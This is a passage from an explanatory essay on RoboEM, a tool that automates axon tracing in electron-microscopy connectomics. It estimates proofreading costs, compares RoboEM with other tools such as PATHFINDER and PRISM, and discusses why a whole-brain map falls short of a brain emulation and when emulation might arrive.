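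The 400-fold figure covers only the correction step, not the microscope time or the computing that turns images into a first reconstruction. Motta's thesis gives enough detail to estimate the computing cost. Most of the automatic analysis in the 2019 project took about 100 hours on 384 processor cores, or roughly 4,100 dollars at the cloud prices in the thesis. If we treat dollars and euros as equal, analysing the block cost about 44,000 with human correction and would cost about 4,200 with RoboEM. RoboEM would therefore cut the cost of the whole analysis roughly tenfold, and the first reconstruction would account for nearly all of what remains.

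Training RoboEM also requires manual tracing. The axon network for the second mouse dataset learned from 21 millimetres of axon that students had reconstructed. Tracing that length at flight-mode speed would take 14 hours, more than the ten-hour equivalent for running RoboEM on the first dataset. A laboratory does this only once per dataset, so the added time matters for a small block but hardly at all for a cubic millimetre.

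People solved more of the crossings than RoboEM did, and the two corrected maps gave similar but not identical results. This difference is probably not worth 40,000 euros to a study that needs the excitatory share to within a few percentage points, but it could be to a study that depends on particular connections.

Schmidt and colleagues also compare RoboEM's computing costs with those of other software. They claim that it costs 5 to 80 times less than other approaches, and that adding it to a reconstruction raises the computing cost by less than 20%. The second claim holds even when the base method is local shape descriptors, a segmentation method with a reported accuracy similar to FFN's at a much lower cost.

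These claims are consistent. An added cost of less than a fifth is at least five times lower, so the bottom of the range probably refers to local shape descriptors. The top probably refers to FFN, because by Motta's figures running FFN on the first mouse dataset would cost about $7,100, and an 80th of that is about $90, close to the estimate of €100 for RoboEM.

But RoboEM is cheaper than these methods largely because they process the entire volume, while RoboEM runs only where their output looks wrong. It can't replace them, and it would cost more with a worse segmentation, which would leave more places for it to run. The 20% figure is more useful for planning a project because it expresses RoboEM's cost as an addition to theirs.

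### What people still have to do

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that RoboEM can "fully replace human annotation for connectomic analyses of increasing difficulty". The evidence supports this claim for analyses of the first mouse dataset, where a researcher studying spine rates, axon types or target preferences could have skipped the 4,000 hours of human annotation and reached much the same conclusions.

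The corrected map still contains errors, with 10.5 splits and merges per millimetre in the larger mouse dataset. At that rate, an axon one centimetre long would contain about a hundred. Axons are easier to trace near their cell bodies, so the real number might be lower, but people would still need to find and fix the remaining errors to map which neuron connects to which. The team did not build such a map with RoboEM, and only estimated how far RoboEM could extend axons in a larger volume.

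Human proofreading also continues elsewhere in connectomics. In September 2025, a year and a half after RoboEM's publication, *Autoproof* described the cost of manual annotation as the current bottleneck in scaling up connectomics. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) lists RoboEM among a decade of attempts to remove that bottleneck and tests whether AI agents could do the proofreading.

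## What does it change for whole-brain maps and brain emulation?

Schmidt and colleagues tested RoboEM on blocks at most 150 micrometres wide, but estimated how it would perform in much larger ones. The software would start from the piece of axon attached to each cell body, run RoboEM at its loose ends, add the pieces it reached and repeat from the new ends. They expect this to add several millimetres of axon per neuron without human help, which they think makes fully automatic maps of "thousands to ten thousand neurons" plausible.

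According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so ten thousand is about one seven-thousandth of them. The extra millimetres would also be spread over an axon's many branches. That may be enough to study a local circuit, but mapping the whole brain requires following each branch to its end.

### What proofreading a mouse brain would cost

The block that annotators corrected in 2019 had a volume of about 0.00054 cubic millimetres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimetres, which is 920,000 times as large. If the work grew in proportion to volume, 4,000 hours would become 3.7 billion, costing 37 billion euros at 10 euros an hour. RoboEM's 400-fold saving would reduce that to the equivalent of about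 9 million hours, or 92 million euros.

That looks affordable, but it wouldn't pay for a finished map, because it excludes the cost of fixing the errors that remain after RoboEM's corrections. At 6 splits per millimetre, a 10-millimetre axon would still have about 60 splits.

Starting the tracing from cell bodies would help. If this cut errors four- to fivefold, as it did for Google's FFN in human cortex, the tracing of a 10-millimetre axon would have 12 to 15 breaks, although the benefit probably shrinks with distance from the cell body. Even with an average of 12 randomly placed breaks per axon, fewer than one axon in 100,000 would be traced without a break.

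People would have to repair those breaks, and their pay would make up most of the cost. RoboEM left about a seventh of the breaks in the larger mouse dataset unrepaired, so the human work of repairing them would fall to about a seventh if each took as long to fix as before. The real saving could be smaller, because the breaks that RoboEM can't repair are probably harder than average for people too.

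Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, commissioned a more careful estimate in 2023. The resulting report, *Scaling up connectomics*, concludes that proofreading a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, more than any other step. Schons cites that study's costs as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. Payne also says proofreading is more than 95% of the total cost, but by these figures it is about 86% to 95%.

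Others cite the same study for different amounts. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives $10 billion in total, while Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, give more than $1 billion for proofreading. The higher figures fit Wellcome's labour estimate of 100,000 person-years better, because $1 billion would allow only $10,000 a year for each proofreader, whereas $7–21 billion would allow $70,000–210,000.

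Work on other brains offers a rough check on the 100,000 person-years. The first map of an adult fruit fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons and, by Payne's figure, about 6,500 times the volume. Schons reports that a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 2,000 working hours a year, these figures give very different totals:

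| Basis of the estimate | Person-years for a mouse brain |
|---|---|
| Fruit fly, scaled by number of neurons | 16,500 |
| Wellcome's estimate | 100,000 |
| Fruit fly, scaled by volume | 215,000 |
| 40 hours for each mouse neuron | 1.4 million |
| The 2019 mouse block, scaled by volume | 1.8 million |

The highest estimated total is more than a hundred times the lowest. The projects began with automatic reconstructions of different quality, and their proofreaders worked to different standards. The saving claimed for a tool therefore depends heavily on which estimate its makers start from.

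### Newer ways to avoid proofreading

In 2025, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released PATHFINDER, a more ambitious system that Januszewski, Templier and colleagues describe in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*. It segments the images, proposes ways to assemble the fragments and checks whether each resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. Schons explains that the network that does this check was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, including how they branch and bend. RoboEM processes only about a micrometre of tissue at a time, so a merge that looks right at that scale may still produce an implausible neuron, which PATHFINDER could reject.

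Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. They report about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method, and proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

Schons writes that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. That is exactly 84 times an earlier estimate of 800 for a person, so it is probably the amount a person can proofread in an hour when starting from PATHFINDER's output. If so, proofreading a mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours of human work, or about 3,700 person-years. That is 27 times less than Wellcome's estimate and 84 times less than the roughly 310,000 person-years implied by the earlier rate. At the pay implied by Wellcome's figures, the work would cost roughly $260–780 million, about as much as imaging or somewhat more.

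PATHFINDER's 7.4 million hours are time that people would spend proofreading. The 9 million hours calculated for RoboEM are its computing cost converted into hours of pay, and the resulting map would still need proofreading. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly, and researchers would have to run both methods on the same tissue to find out which traces axons better.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its method, PRISM, each neuron makes a random combination of protein tags that serves as its barcode. Researchers swell the tissue, stain the tags and photograph them with a light microscope. Payne describes a version with 18 tags, each present or absent, which allows 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations.

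If pieces of axon on either side of a damaged spot have the same barcode, software can join them without tracing through the damage. E11 Bio (2025) lists bridging such gaps among PRISM's abilities. This could help near image defects, where most of the major merges in RoboEM's maps occurred.

Barcodes alone can't identify every neuron in a mouse brain yet. With 70 million neurons and 262,144 combinations, an average of about 270 neurons would share each barcode. Those neurons would mostly be far apart, so tracing could usually distinguish them. Payne still hopes to reach millions or even billions of combinations. The pilot study covered only part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

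In December 2024, Payne predicted a complete mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the projected cost. Schons also describes a path to one in about five years for $100 million, but later in the same essay says the first would cost "the low hundreds of millions". Storage could push the cost above either figure. Payne notes that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they arrived.

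Other tools offer smaller savings. On the male fruit fly's nervous system, *Autoproof* achieved 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% less cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments, which would have taken people about four years to do. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time.

No laboratory has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wellcome's 2024 grant *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* supports work on complete vertebrate brains "to the mouse and beyond". Jain and Lichtman write in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that many laboratories are still trying to devise an approach to the full mouse connectome.

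Work on smaller brains and samples also continues. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a fly's brain and central nervous system. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes neuroscientist Davi Bock's project to bring fast electron microscopy to other areas of biology.

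A human brain is about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain requires 20 electron microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. Imaging a human brain the same way would take about 240,000 microscope-years, and cheaper tracing would not reduce that. The neuroscientist Forrest Collman told The New York Times in April 2025 that a human map felt "outside the range of what is possible".

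### Why a map is not an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or report that it didn't.

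Building an emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a model that combines them. RoboEM helps with one stage of the mapping, the tracing of nerve fibres.

Much can remain unexplained after the mapping is finished. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and its connectome was mapped four decades ago. Models now reproduce some of its behaviours, but Jain and Lichtman write that a full account linking its genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been "elusive".

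Models of larger brains are also incomplete. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When they fed sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity reasonably matched recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced feeding and grooming responses. But the team silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

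A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Better tracing could eventually replace such guesses about wiring, but a model also needs data that tracing can't provide.

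Some of the missing data is molecular. An electron microscope shows the location and size of a synapse, but reveals little about its receptors or the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can also change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its structure. Two brains with the same wiring diagram could therefore behave differently. Expansion microscopy has an advantage because researchers can stain particular proteins in the same tissue they trace.

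Recordings of brain activity are further behind. Schons reports that the best methods can follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would give 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal) from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

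Learning is even harder to emulate, because a connectome shows the synapses at the moment of death but not the rules by which experience strengthens, weakens or removes them. Researchers can't image the same synapses again a week later, because slicing or swelling the tissue destroys the brain. A model with fixed synapses might behave realistically for a short time, but it couldn't form lasting memories.

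Cheaper tracing would be most useful for emulation in small animals, where researchers can record the activity of much of the brain before they map it. Teams from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that proofreading was the most laborious part of the project, which had cost more than $10 million since 2019. With many such datasets, researchers could test how well a brain's wiring and molecules predict its activity. Those predictions would matter even more in mammals, where complete recordings probably won't be possible for some time.

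### When emulation might arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years, given roughly $100 million. If that succeeds, Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons says that costs could easily be ten times higher than forecast, and that emulation could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for the human, which could put human emulation near the end of the century. The central cost estimate for a human emulation also assumes large savings that nobody has yet achieved. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone, even with proofreading largely automated. These forecasts are for a generic brain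 built from many individuals' data, not a copy of a particular person with their memories.

Given these dates, anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can) within 20 years should expect it before human emulation. The difference in resources also suggests this order, since companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. A large shift in funding or a long halt to AI development could change the order. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer by giving it human thought and behaviour, but is now less certain that this would work because AI is developing so fast.

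If general AI came first, it could probably do all the tracing and proofreading, since that work requires only images and computers. Laboratories would still have to prepare and image the tissue. They would also need to test the whole process on mice before trying it on a human brain, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not later stain a molecule they had missed.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps. Dozens of steps depend on one another, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. The work also requires expensive equipment and skills that take years to learn in the laboratory, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions. New findings could also add work, for example if an accurate model needed hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

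Some of these limits are easier to reduce than others. More microscopes can shorten the imaging, and better AI might reduce the amount of data needed. But an experiment on how synapses change over several weeks has to run for several weeks, and its results may determine what the next experiment has to measure.
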